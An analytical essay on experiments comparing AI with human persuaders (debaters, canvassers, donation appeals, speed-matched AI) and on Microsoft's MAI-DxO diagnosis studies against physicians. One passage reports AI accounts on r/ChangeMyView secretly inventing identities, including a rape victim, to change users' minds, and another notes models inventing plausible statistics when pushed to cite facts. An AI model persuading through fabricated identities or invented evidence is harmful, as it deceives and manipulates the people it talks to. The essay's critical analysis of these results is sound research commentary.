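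*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025. The analysis found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, but the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Recruiting better persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders what the earlier groups had lacked. In their Studies 1 and 3, participants first rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, such as that the UK should keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The score was the average of three items, each rated from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched each participant with a human or AI persuader for a live typed conversation. Participants were not told which they had. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants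 then rated the position again.

Some participants instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Ratings can change between two measurements for reasons unrelated to persuasion, so the researchers counted only the difference from this control group. An effect of 5 points means people ended up agreeing 5 points more than similar people who had the non-political chat.

The AI side used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were prompted to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The human side had four groups.

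| | Random laypeople | Selected laypeople | Elite debaters | Professional canvassers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 132 UK crowd workers | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 19 people from a UK firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations |
| Hourly pay | £12 | £24 | £30 | £140 |
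| Bonuses | £10 for the top 10% | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8 per conversation | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8.50 per conversation | £250 to £1,000 for the top four |
| Preparation | None | Four days' notice | 21 days' notice and about eight paid hours of research | Seven days' notice |
| Practice | None | About 13 conversations | About five conversations | None |
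| Effect, in points | 4.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| AI's lead, in points | 8.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were chosen through four elimination rounds over three weeks, with nearly 9,500 conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group then had to argue the same ones. For both the selected laypeople and the debaters, the bonus for each conversation depended on how persuasive they were relative to AI.

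### Why the lead shrank but didn't disappear

The debaters' effect was 3.6 points larger than the random laypeople's. A study that tested only random laypeople would still have found AI ahead, but its estimate of the lead would have been almost 80% too high if applied to expert debaters.

The tournament winners were better persuaders to begin with, but they also earned twice as much per hour as the random laypeople and had practised, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from talent and how much from pay or preparation. Paying a random group the winners' rates and giving it the same practice would have separated these explanations.

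The gains also got smaller, with selected laypeople scoring 2.5 points higher than random ones, and elite debaters only 1.1 points higher than selected laypeople, which is within the margin of error. The canvassers earned by far the most per hour and had the most experience persuading strangers, yet they did slightly worse than the tournament winners. They had no practice on the website and no paid time to research the issues, so their score may understate what they could do even in a typed chat.

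Recruiting more persuasive people helps less when people differ little in effectiveness, and here the typical spread between persuaders within a group was only about 0.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of each of the 275 people in the studies with laypeople and debaters. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching, while AI averaged 13.9 points in those studies.

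Each debater held only about 18 conversations in Study 1, so the researchers' method pulled those individual estimates towards the group average, which makes exceptional people harder to spot. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI's average, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would have produced if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI. Someone who can match AI may exist, but the studies found no evidence of one.

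AI's lead over coached debaters vanished once the AI had to write at human speed and length. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can put into a reply. Selecting better people did little to reduce that advantage, since even the best debaters are limited by how fast they can type.

Other possible limits on people's performance seem less important. People often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective, so fatigue probably wasn't holding them back. Their practice was of limited use because the debaters got no feedback on how persuasive they had been and the tournament entrants learned only whether they had advanced. Later coaching included feedback but didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

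The size of AI's lead depends on which AI results are used. The table uses AI's average across three studies. Compared only with the AI in their own study, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points instead of 4.6. Including the canvassers' study lowers AI's average from 13.9 to about 12.9, so AI apparently did worse there. The canvassers may therefore have trailed the AI in their own study by less than 5.9 points, and their audience may have been harder to persuade than the debaters'.

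AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who initially agreed less with the position, at 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 for those three-quarters of the way up. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since people who already agree have less room to be persuaded by anyone.

### Raising money for charity

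People can change their answer on a scale without changing what they do, so in Study 4 Hackenburg and colleagues asked canvassers and AI to raise money for Save the Children. After a typed conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

This tested the canvassers better than the policy debates did, because it matched their work. Their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The 18 canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

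AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or nearly 15 pence more per person. The June version of the paper put the lead at 10.8 points and described AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio compares the increases in donations over a control group, 17.2 points for AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, not the total amounts collected. The ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from almost zero to 12.8 points, but the evidence that AI was ahead is strong.

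Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that we may learn little about ordinary giving from donations of less than a pound. The firm's record supports this, since its 22,583 donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36 each. Giving away part of a small study bonus is a much easier decision than giving £36 to someone at the door, and persuading people to do each may take different skills. The experiment does show that AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions to a small choice with real money.

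### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey. About ten months had passed for most people in Studies 1 and 2 (Study 2 tested coached debaters and a slowed-down AI), and about five months for those in the canvassers' studies.

AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Participants from the donation study got another £1 bonus and could again give some of it away, but the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation.

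The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. Still, the drop is large enough to affect what the result means. AI was clearly better at changing what people said at the end of a conversation, but for someone who wants to change minds for a year, a single chat with either AI or a person achieved little. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election may not need a lasting effect. Repeated conversations might have longer-lasting effects, but the study didn't test them.

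### Paid strangers, typing

The participants earned about £12 an hour for these conversations. Outside a study, most people can close the chat or shut the door, and getting a stranger's attention is a large part of a canvasser's job. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), similarly says that people have some choice over whether to open themselves to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to get elsewhere.

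The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than a world champion debater, and prize money could not have given the debaters that trust.

Linch and Tadepalli both think that AI's persuasion results in experiments haven't carried over to the real world. Linch's best guess is that AI is somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion broadly defined, including building relationships and holding mass attention. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive as the studies suggest, its effects should be visible by now. Their scepticism about real-world impact seems reasonable, but it isn't strong evidence against the conversational result, because a system can be very persuasive in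 conversation and still have little influence if few people choose to talk to it.

Linch also describes a case with an unpaid audience. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts did better than about 98% of real users at changing minds, which suggests that AI's ability to persuade isn't confined to paid surveys. But the accounts invented identities, including that of a rape victim, which gave them an advantage over anyone who argued honestly. Unlike most voters, the forum's users had also asked to be challenged.

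The canvassers' most important limit was having to type. They normally work by voice and in person, where they can see that someone is losing interest, change their tone or seem likeable. A typed chat removes all of this and requires fast, fluent typing, which has little to do with their job. The website also blocked pasting, so they couldn't save time with prepared text.

Participants in the donation study rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. AI may be better even at building rapport, or people who build rapport with their faces and voices may be unable to do it by typing. The study has no spoken condition to separate the two explanations.

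The evidence is mixed on whether canvassers would persuade much better by speaking than by typing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and none from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. This makes it less likely that speech would greatly change the canvassers' results. But they also cite field experiments in which canvassers' personal conversations changed political attitudes durably, whereas human persuaders' effects in the typed chats had almost disappeared at follow-up. This contrast is only suggestive because the topics and audiences differed, but it is a reason not to treat the typed score as a measure of how well canvassers persuade in person.

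If the canvassers could speak and the AI used a synthetic voice, the canvassers would recover their advantage. The AI might lose some of its own, because it couldn't deliver several hundred words in an instant, as it can on a screen. A fair test of canvassing would compare the two by phone, or at least let the canvassers speak.

Hackenburg and colleagues called the first version of their paper, from June 2026, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Their November revision added "in text-based dialogue" to the title, which limits the claim to the conditions they tested.

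## AI persuasion when speed and message length are matched

In Study 1, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At their own pace, the debaters would have needed more than eight minutes to write 294 words. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap in persuasiveness. The AI still led by 4.1 points when they coached the debaters, but its lead disappeared when they made it write at human speed and length.

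### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the 56 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could review their Study 1 conversations, see how far the other person's view had shifted in each one, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Then they argued the same issues again for the same prizes, plus a bonus that averaged about £10 per conversation.

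The debaters started to write more like the AI, but their effect on attitudes rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of −0.5 to +2.5. Their messages grew by about 10 words, or 19%, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. A checkable claim is a factual statement that someone could look up, whether or not it is true. Some improvement in persuasion was reasonable to expect, because people have become better at board games by studying programs that beat the best human players.

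This result is compatible with no gain from coaching, but also with a gain of 2 points, so it doesn't show that coaching is useless. It does rule out a gain large enough to match the AI, which had led the debaters by 6.0 points in Study 1.

Study 2 had no uncoached debaters for comparison, so the debaters' 1.0-point improvement includes the effect of anything else that changed between the studies, such as their growing familiarity with the issues and the website. AI's lead shrank by 1.9 points, from 6.0 to 4.1, which is more than the debaters improved. The 6.0 covers all 56 debaters but the 4.1 covers only the 43 who came back, so the lead may have shrunk partly because weaker debaters were more likely to drop out.

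The tool could show the debaters what the AI would have written, but it couldn't help them type it. Typing a single 294-word reply would have taken more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. Debaters may be able to learn in eight hours which facts persuade people about the state pension age, but they can't learn to type five times as fast in that time.

### Slowing the AI down

For the other half of Study 2, the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message, close to the debaters' averages in Study 1. They drew each delay at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred near 92 seconds, with the extremes cut off, so the replies didn't all take the same time.

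Length was harder to control. When the prompt asked for messages of a certain length, some models kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day with this formula:

target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

- E is the average length of a debater's message in Study 1, which stays fixed.
- M is the average length of the model's messages so far.
- p is the share of the planned conversations already collected.
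- The target is the length that the prompt asks for that day.

The messages already written contribute pM to the final average, and the remaining ones will contribute (1 − p) times their average length. Setting the sum equal to E and solving for that unknown length gives the formula. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averages 45 words from then on, its final average will be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51 words.

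Models didn't always meet their length targets, so the researchers repeated the calculation. If this model wrote 50 words per message instead of 45 until data collection was 60% complete, its running average would be about 56.7 words and its next target would be 42.5.

This procedure matches average length over the whole study but lets individual messages vary, so some participants met an AI that wrote more than a typical debater and others met one that wrote less. This variation has little effect on a comparison of group averages, as long as adding ten words increases persuasion about as much as removing ten reduces it.

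The table compares the three kinds of persuader in Study 2. The debaters' word and claim counts are worked out from their reported increases after coaching.

| | Coached debaters | AI at human speed and length | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | About 61 | 51 (target) | 294 |
| Time per message | About 95 seconds before coaching | 92 seconds (target) | Under a second |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 4.6 | About 12 | About 37 |
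| Effect on attitudes, in points | 9.7 | About 9.7 | About 14 |

### How close the tie is

In Study 2, the difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The paper reports this as non-significant, but the interval also rules out a lead as large as the unrestricted AI's 4.1 points. Its upper limit, a lead of 1.6 points, is below the lower limit for the unrestricted AI, a lead of 2.5. A smaller study might have put the restricted AI 3 points ahead, with an interval from −2 to +8. That result would also be non-significant, but it would not rule out a 4.1-point lead.

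Comparing the two versions of the AI directly leads to the same conclusion. The restricted version was 4.2 points less persuasive, with an interval from 2.8 to 5.5.

An interval this narrow doesn't prove that the two sides are exactly equal. A lead of 1.5 points would be about 15% of the debaters' effect, which a campaign might care about. Whether the result is a tie depends on the smallest difference that matters, which researchers should ideally choose before they see the data. The debaters and the restricted AI tied if that difference is 2 points, but the study was too small to tell if it is 1 point.

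The restricted AI tied with the strongest human group in the research. Random crowd workers moved attitudes by 4.7 points, so the restricted AI was about twice as persuasive as they were, despite writing at a human pace. The tournament winners moved attitudes by 7.2 points, about 2.5 less than the restricted AI. These comparisons are less secure because they are between different studies, but the studies used the same website, issues and rating scale, and the 5-point gap with crowd workers is probably too large to come from differences between the studies alone. Speed and length therefore seem to account for only about half of AI's lead over ordinary people.

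### Differences that remained

The researchers based the AI's message length on Study 1, before the debaters had been coached. By Study 2 the debaters were writing about 61 words per message, so the AI's messages were about a sixth shorter than theirs. A stricter match would have allowed the AI another 10 words per message, which might have put it slightly ahead.

The number of turns wasn't matched either. Participants could end a conversation any time after the second turn, and the averages ranged from 4.7 to 6.5 turns depending on the kind of persuader. At 51 words a message, a difference of 1.8 turns adds about 90 words. Correcting for this statistically could hide some of a persuader's effect, because people may stay longer with a persuader who interests them and be persuaded partly by the extra turns. The researchers could have fixed the number of turns for everyone, but that would have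 kept some people in conversations they wanted to leave.

The restricted AI may also have performed below its best. Its prompt told it to persuade by providing information, which is a natural strategy at 294 words but may be a poor one at 51. The debaters had held about 25 practice conversations and seen which of their arguments worked, while the AI got no comparable help in adapting to short messages. However, the debaters had spent about 16 paid hours preparing for ten issues, and the AI matched them without studying any.

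### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it gets more information into a conversation. The restrictions on speed and message length cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it became less persuasive. Across the groups of people and versions of AI in Studies 1 and 2, those that made more claims changed attitudes more. Claim counts accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness.

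Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account fairly well. The restrictions took nearly 12 points off ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and nearly 12 off ratings of how much people had learned. Ratings of how enjoyable the AI was and how well it understood people fell by about half as much. But someone who has just changed their mind may rate the arguments highly for that reason, so these ratings could partly result from persuasion.

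Only some of this evidence comes from random assignment. The study randomly assigned participants to talk to the restricted AI, the unrestricted AI or a debater, so the restrictions caused the 4.2-point loss. But the restrictions combined a word limit with a delay, and the study can't separate their effects. Separating them would have required two more versions of the AI, one that sent short messages immediately and one that sent long messages after a delay. The study also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, which fell because the messages got shorter. Shorter messages also leave less room for explanation, examples and answers to objections.

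The 89% figure comes from 13 averages, one for each group of people or version of AI. So close a fit across 13 points is very unlikely to be luck, but it can't show that claims were the cause, because anything else that rises in the same order, such as total words, would fit about as well. Only four of the points are human groups. Claims also accounted for 89% of the variation among those four, but four random points would fall that close to a straight line about 6% of the time. The human groups that made more claims also tended to be better selected, better paid or better prepared.

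A rough calculation suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The analysis treats claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling should add about the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI, each doubling is worth about 2.6 points. At that rate, the coached debaters' 54% increase in claims should have gained them about 1.6 points, which is roughly consistent with the measured gain of 1.0. But the restricted AI made more than two and a half times as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. They tied, and the interval rules out a lead that large.

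The researchers' own regression, which compares people with AI after adjusting for the number of claims each made, hints at the same problem. Without the restricted AI, people were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, but with it included, they were 1.4 points more persuasive. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Hackenburg and colleagues can reasonably say that claims could account for much of AI's advantage. But the estimate moved in the debaters' favour when the regression included the restricted AI, the only version whose claim count comes near the human range.

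Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive because it came with more argument. The AI's messages shrank to about a sixth of their former length, but the number of claims fell only to about a third, leaving less room to explain each one. Twelve facts with little explanation may persuade no better than five that a champion debater has chosen and explained. Alternatively, the delay may have made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts.

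#### Seeming more human

The restrictions also raised the AI's ratings for human-likeness by 7.5 points, which suggests another explanation, because people may resist a human persuader more than a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its opinions were fixed, and Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with it.

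Participants in Study 2 weren't told whether they were talking to an AI. They could guess if 294 well-organised words arrived in under a second, but might not if they waited a minute and a half for 51 words. Part of the restricted AI's loss of persuasiveness could therefore come from participants arguing back more. This probably isn't the main cause, because a 7.5-point change in a rating is much weaker than being told outright, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. However, that research tested labels on messages, and Tomaino's effect depends on people having the chance to argue back. Counting participants' counterarguments in the Study 2 transcripts would be a simple way to check.

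#### Facts, true and false

Better evidence that information matters comes from earlier experiments on AI alone. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that prompting a model to include many facts made it more persuasive, while tailoring its answers to the person's attitudes and demographics had little effect. Changing the prompt tests the role of information more directly than comparing groups that differ in many ways, though a prompt can also change more than the number of facts.

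In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford welcomed the 2025 results because they suggested that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, without any special verbal tricks. In his commentary on the contest with debaters, which Techdirt quotes, he calls fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". He argues that what people can be persuaded of ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

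Stafford's argument would be stronger if the claims were reliably true. A count of checkable claims includes false ones, and pushing a model to produce more facts can make it less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when its prompt told it to rely on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling. In the contest with people, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Stafford is right that this isn't magic, but a model can invent plausible statistics, and participants in a 14-minute chat had little opportunity to check 37 claims, so they may have been responding to the appearance of evidence.

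It is also uncertain whether more facts would help human persuaders as much as they help AI. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher quoted in the same *Science News* article, suspects that people see humans as more fallible than machines. If so, a debater who recited the AI's 37 claims word for word might persuade fewer people than the AI did. The coaching experiment can't settle this because the debaters added fewer than two claims per conversation.

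### No pasting and no typing ahead

The website blocked pasting and kept the debaters from typing until the other person had replied. Both rules made them slower than they would be in a normal chat. A debater who had spent hours researching the monarchy had to retype every figure in every conversation and wait while a participant spent a minute writing an answer.

The ban on pasting was meant to keep out AI-written text, which would have ruined the human baseline. That is a good reason, but Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the rules may have slowed people compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. For example, people in sales or customer service who handle the same objections every day would want to keep such answers on file.

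The rules do little harm to the matched comparison because the researchers set the AI's delay from the debaters' actual times, which slowed the AI down too. The rules matter more for the unrestricted AI's 4.1-point lead, part of which may be due to the website.

A fairer version could have let each debater write a set of passages beforehand, under supervision, and insert them with a click. This would remove a limit on people instead of imposing one on the AI, as Study 2 did. It would also test much better than coaching did whether the number of claims explains the AI's advantage. If the amount of information persuades people, debaters with 200-word passages ready to send should close much of the gap. If they don't, the AI's advantage may lie in writing long answers that respond to what the person has just said, which prepared text can't do.

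### Whether speed is part of persuasion

In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) calls the limits on speed and length "artificial constraints" on AI. Linch similarly describes Study 2 as adding boosts for people and handicaps for AI until the two sides matched. Both treat the unrestricted AI as the real competitor. A campaign choosing between AI and people for an online chat would do the same.

Speed also includes how quickly a persuader can think. To make 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes, a persuader has to recall them, pick the ones that answer the other person's doubts and put them in order. Competitive debaters train to do this, and debate rewards those who can produce a lot of evidence quickly. Calling the same ability unfair in a machine would be the double standard that Canaan and colleagues noticed in games.

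Debaters don't practice typing for debates, and nobody judges them on it. A person speaking at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute would say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's 294. Much of the fivefold difference in message length may therefore come from having to type. When speed and length were matched, Study 2 found no sign that AI persuades more per message than the best debaters do.

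The restrictions removed quick recall and quick typing together, so Study 2 does not separate their effects. If most of the 4.2 points came from recall, the AI has a real advantage in the skill that debaters practise, but if most came from typing, its advantage would shrink as soon as people could talk. Letting debaters dictate their replies would remove only the typing advantage, and would test their ability better than either condition in Study 2.

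Techdirt expects AI to become even more persuasive as its knowledge and speed improve. More knowledge may help, but replies that already arrive in under a second can't get noticeably faster, and people still need over a minute to read 294 words. If doubling the number of claims always increases persuasion by the same amount, gaining another 2 or 3 points would require people to take in more than 70 claims in one conversation.

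Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", partly because the AI was free to write long paragraphs. He cites a 2026 US midterm campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom responded. For that campaign, a 51-word message is probably closer to normal use than a 294-word one, so the restricted AI is the better guide to how the chatbots would compare with a skilled human texter. When someone opens a chatbot to ask about a policy, they have already chosen to read the answer, so the AI can write at full length and speed.

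## Medical diagnosis with and without reference materials

Microsoft's first comparison of its diagnostic system with physicians barred the physicians from looking anything up, a stricter limit than in the persuasion studies, whose website kept people from pasting in prepared text. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that the system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. A second study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gave physicians reference materials and added more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO still led, by 83% to 36% on the difficult cases and by 80% to 47% on the emergency ones, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

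### Questions, tests and a single diagnosis

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the test from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2017. The journal picks such cases because they are hard and instructive. Each one starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and the physician or AI then has three options:

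1. Ask about the patient's history or the findings of a physical examination.
2. Order a specific test, such as a chest scan.
3. Commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model with the full case file answers the player's questions. It reveals only what the player asks for and refuses vague requests. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, it invents a result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of these answers found none that gave the diagnosis away.

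Each round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system. The costs don't affect whether a diagnosis counts as correct, but a player who orders every available scan will have a high total.

OpenAI's o3 model marks each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians independently marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on only five, so marking errors can't explain much of the gap.

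MAI-DxO is software that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, and another argues against the leading one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. By itself, the language model o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis, for $3,431. Within MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right one, for $795.

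### The 2025 baseline

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window and could take as long as they liked, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases each at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. The paper's description of their working conditions doesn't mention pay. The physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so they couldn't adjust to the marking.

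The physicians got 19.9% of cases right on average, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO, running o3, got 81.9% in its standard form and 85.5% when several simulated panels worked in parallel. The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so this mismatch didn't create the lead.

MAI-DxO's advantage over the physicians didn't come from ordering more tests, either. A version with a budget diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at about $2,400 per case, while the physicians spent an average of $2,963.

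Nori and colleagues banned outside sources for two reasons. The original cases are online, so a physician with a search engine might find the answer, and some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". The ban makes sense for that purpose, but it produces a poor baseline for claims about how well physicians do their jobs, because they can normally look things up. Margondai and colleagues discount the result for this reason, and because a company was evaluating its own product. Nori and colleagues call their physician scores a "first-order approximation" and acknowledge that physicians in practice use search engines, textbooks and colleagues.

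### What looking things up was worth

In the 2026 study, primary care doctors and general internists again worked alone. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians scored 22% on the difficult cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. The table shows these scores beside the 2025 result for MAI-DxO's standard form.

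| | Physicians | MAI-DxO | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, difficult cases, no references | 19.9% | 81.9% | 62 |
| 2026, difficult cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| 2026, difficult cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 |

Physicians' scores on the difficult cases rose by about 16 points between the two headline results. About 14 of those points are the difference between physicians with and without references in 2026, and the other two come from other changes. Being unable to look things up therefore seems to account for a little under a quarter of AI's 61-point lead. The change looks bigger when expressed as the ratio of AI's score to physicians' score, which fell from more than four to 2.3, mostly because a ratio is very sensitive to the lower score when that score is small.

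The 14 points measure the effect of reference materials only if the physicians in the two conditions were otherwise alike. Looking things up also takes time, so part of the gain may come from thinking about each case for longer. The risk from search engines described in the 2025 study applies here too, since a physician who found the published case or read an AI summary would score higher without diagnosing any better. This probably didn't happen often, because physicians who could easily find the published answers would have scored far above 36%.

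Physicians did 11 points better on the emergency cases than on the difficult ones, while MAI-DxO did 3 points worse, which suggests that the choice of cases had exaggerated MAI-DxO's lead. Because the cases were different, the 47% on emergency cases isn't further evidence about the effect of references.

The AI's score also depended on how the testers set it up. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5.5 got 72% of the difficult cases right with a short, simple prompt and almost 87% within MAI-DxO. That 15-point gain is about as large as the one physicians got from reference materials. GPT-5 gained only about four points from 78.9%, and neither model improved much on the emergency cases. Microsoft's researchers replied that gains naturally shrink as scores approach the maximum,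 and that MAI-DxO also reduces costs. Most of the lead over physicians comes from the underlying models rather than the simulated panel.

### Generalists, specialists and teams

The cases came from across medicine, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that expecting any single doctor to master the full range would be unrealistic. In their example, a primary care physician who suspects an unusual cancer forms some initial ideas and refers the patient to an oncologist, who directs the advanced tests. The simulation doesn't allow referrals. A physician who recognises the general type of disease but gets its cause wrong receives a score of 3, which counts as a failure, even if that diagnosis would have been enough to send a real patient to the right specialist.

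TechCrunch made the same objection to the 2026 study, pointing out that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. Reference materials didn't address this, because a generalist can look up a rare disease in a textbook but still lacks a specialist's years of experience with it.

Specialists would probably do better in their own fields, though nobody has measured by how much. Sending each case straight to the right kind of specialist would give them a clue, since an infectious disease expert could guess that the patient has an infection. A fairer design would start every case with a generalist, who could pay to consult a specialist, just as players now pay for tests.

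Teams are another matter. The 21 physicians in the 2025 study made 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or about 14 per case. Suppose that each physician had a 20% chance on every case, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the 14 would get a given case right is

1 − 0.8¹⁴ − 14 × 0.2 × 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.80

By the standard that ARC Prize used for its puzzles, the same physicians would have scored about 80%, level with the AI, though the real figure is probably lower because some cases are much harder than others. This baseline would also be generous, because a hospital team has to settle on one diagnosis without knowing which two members are right. But physicians who confer can correct each other, so a team's score could be well above 20%. Asking groups of three or four physicians to agree on a diagnosis would have tested this.

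Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole teams, and leave the question open. o3 got 78.6% right without MAI-DxO's simulated team, so simulating a team doesn't in itself make the comparison with lone physicians unfair. The AI does have a real advantage over a lone generalist in its breadth of knowledge, but hospitals get breadth by employing many doctors.

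### A patient made of text

Physicians in the simulation can't see the patient, so they have to think to ask about signs they would normally notice at once, such as yellow skin or a struggle for breath. Language models don't have this disadvantage, because text is their normal input. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports the same limitation in a different study of AI diagnosis, whose authors stress that clinicians also have to take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

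The text also removes some of the hardest parts of the job for both sides. Someone has already examined the patient and put the findings into clinical language. The simulated patient admitted to swallowing hand sanitiser as soon as the AI asked, which a real patient might not have.

The physicians' 47% on the emergency cases gives some reason to think that the format lowered their scores, since hospitals would surely notice if working doctors misdiagnosed more than half of their typical emergency patients. But these physicians were generalists, and an emergency doctor often needs only to stabilise a patient and decide where to send them, without naming the final diagnosis. So the 47% probably underestimates how well emergency departments serve their patients, though it could still be a fair measure of how often a generalist working alone would name the disease. Testing physicians on live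 or recorded patients would show how much the format lowers their scores.

Dominic King, who leads health work at Microsoft AI, defends the simulation as more realistic than earlier tests. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, he says AI systems now pass multiple-choice exams easily but adds, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." He is right that deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosis, and that exams leave it out.

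### Rare diseases and familiar cases

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", medical slang for rare and common diseases. All the patients in the 2025 study were ill and none had a harmless complaint, so a system that always looked for something serious would never have raised a false alarm. Nori and colleagues accept that they couldn't measure false alarms and didn't know whether the results would apply to everyday medicine.

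The emergency cases are a partial answer, since they show a smaller but continued lead on more ordinary illness. But they came from a database of emergency admissions, which probably contains few of the healthy but worried people whom family doctors often see. A fair test of everyday diagnosis would include such people and would penalise unnecessary scans and treatment.

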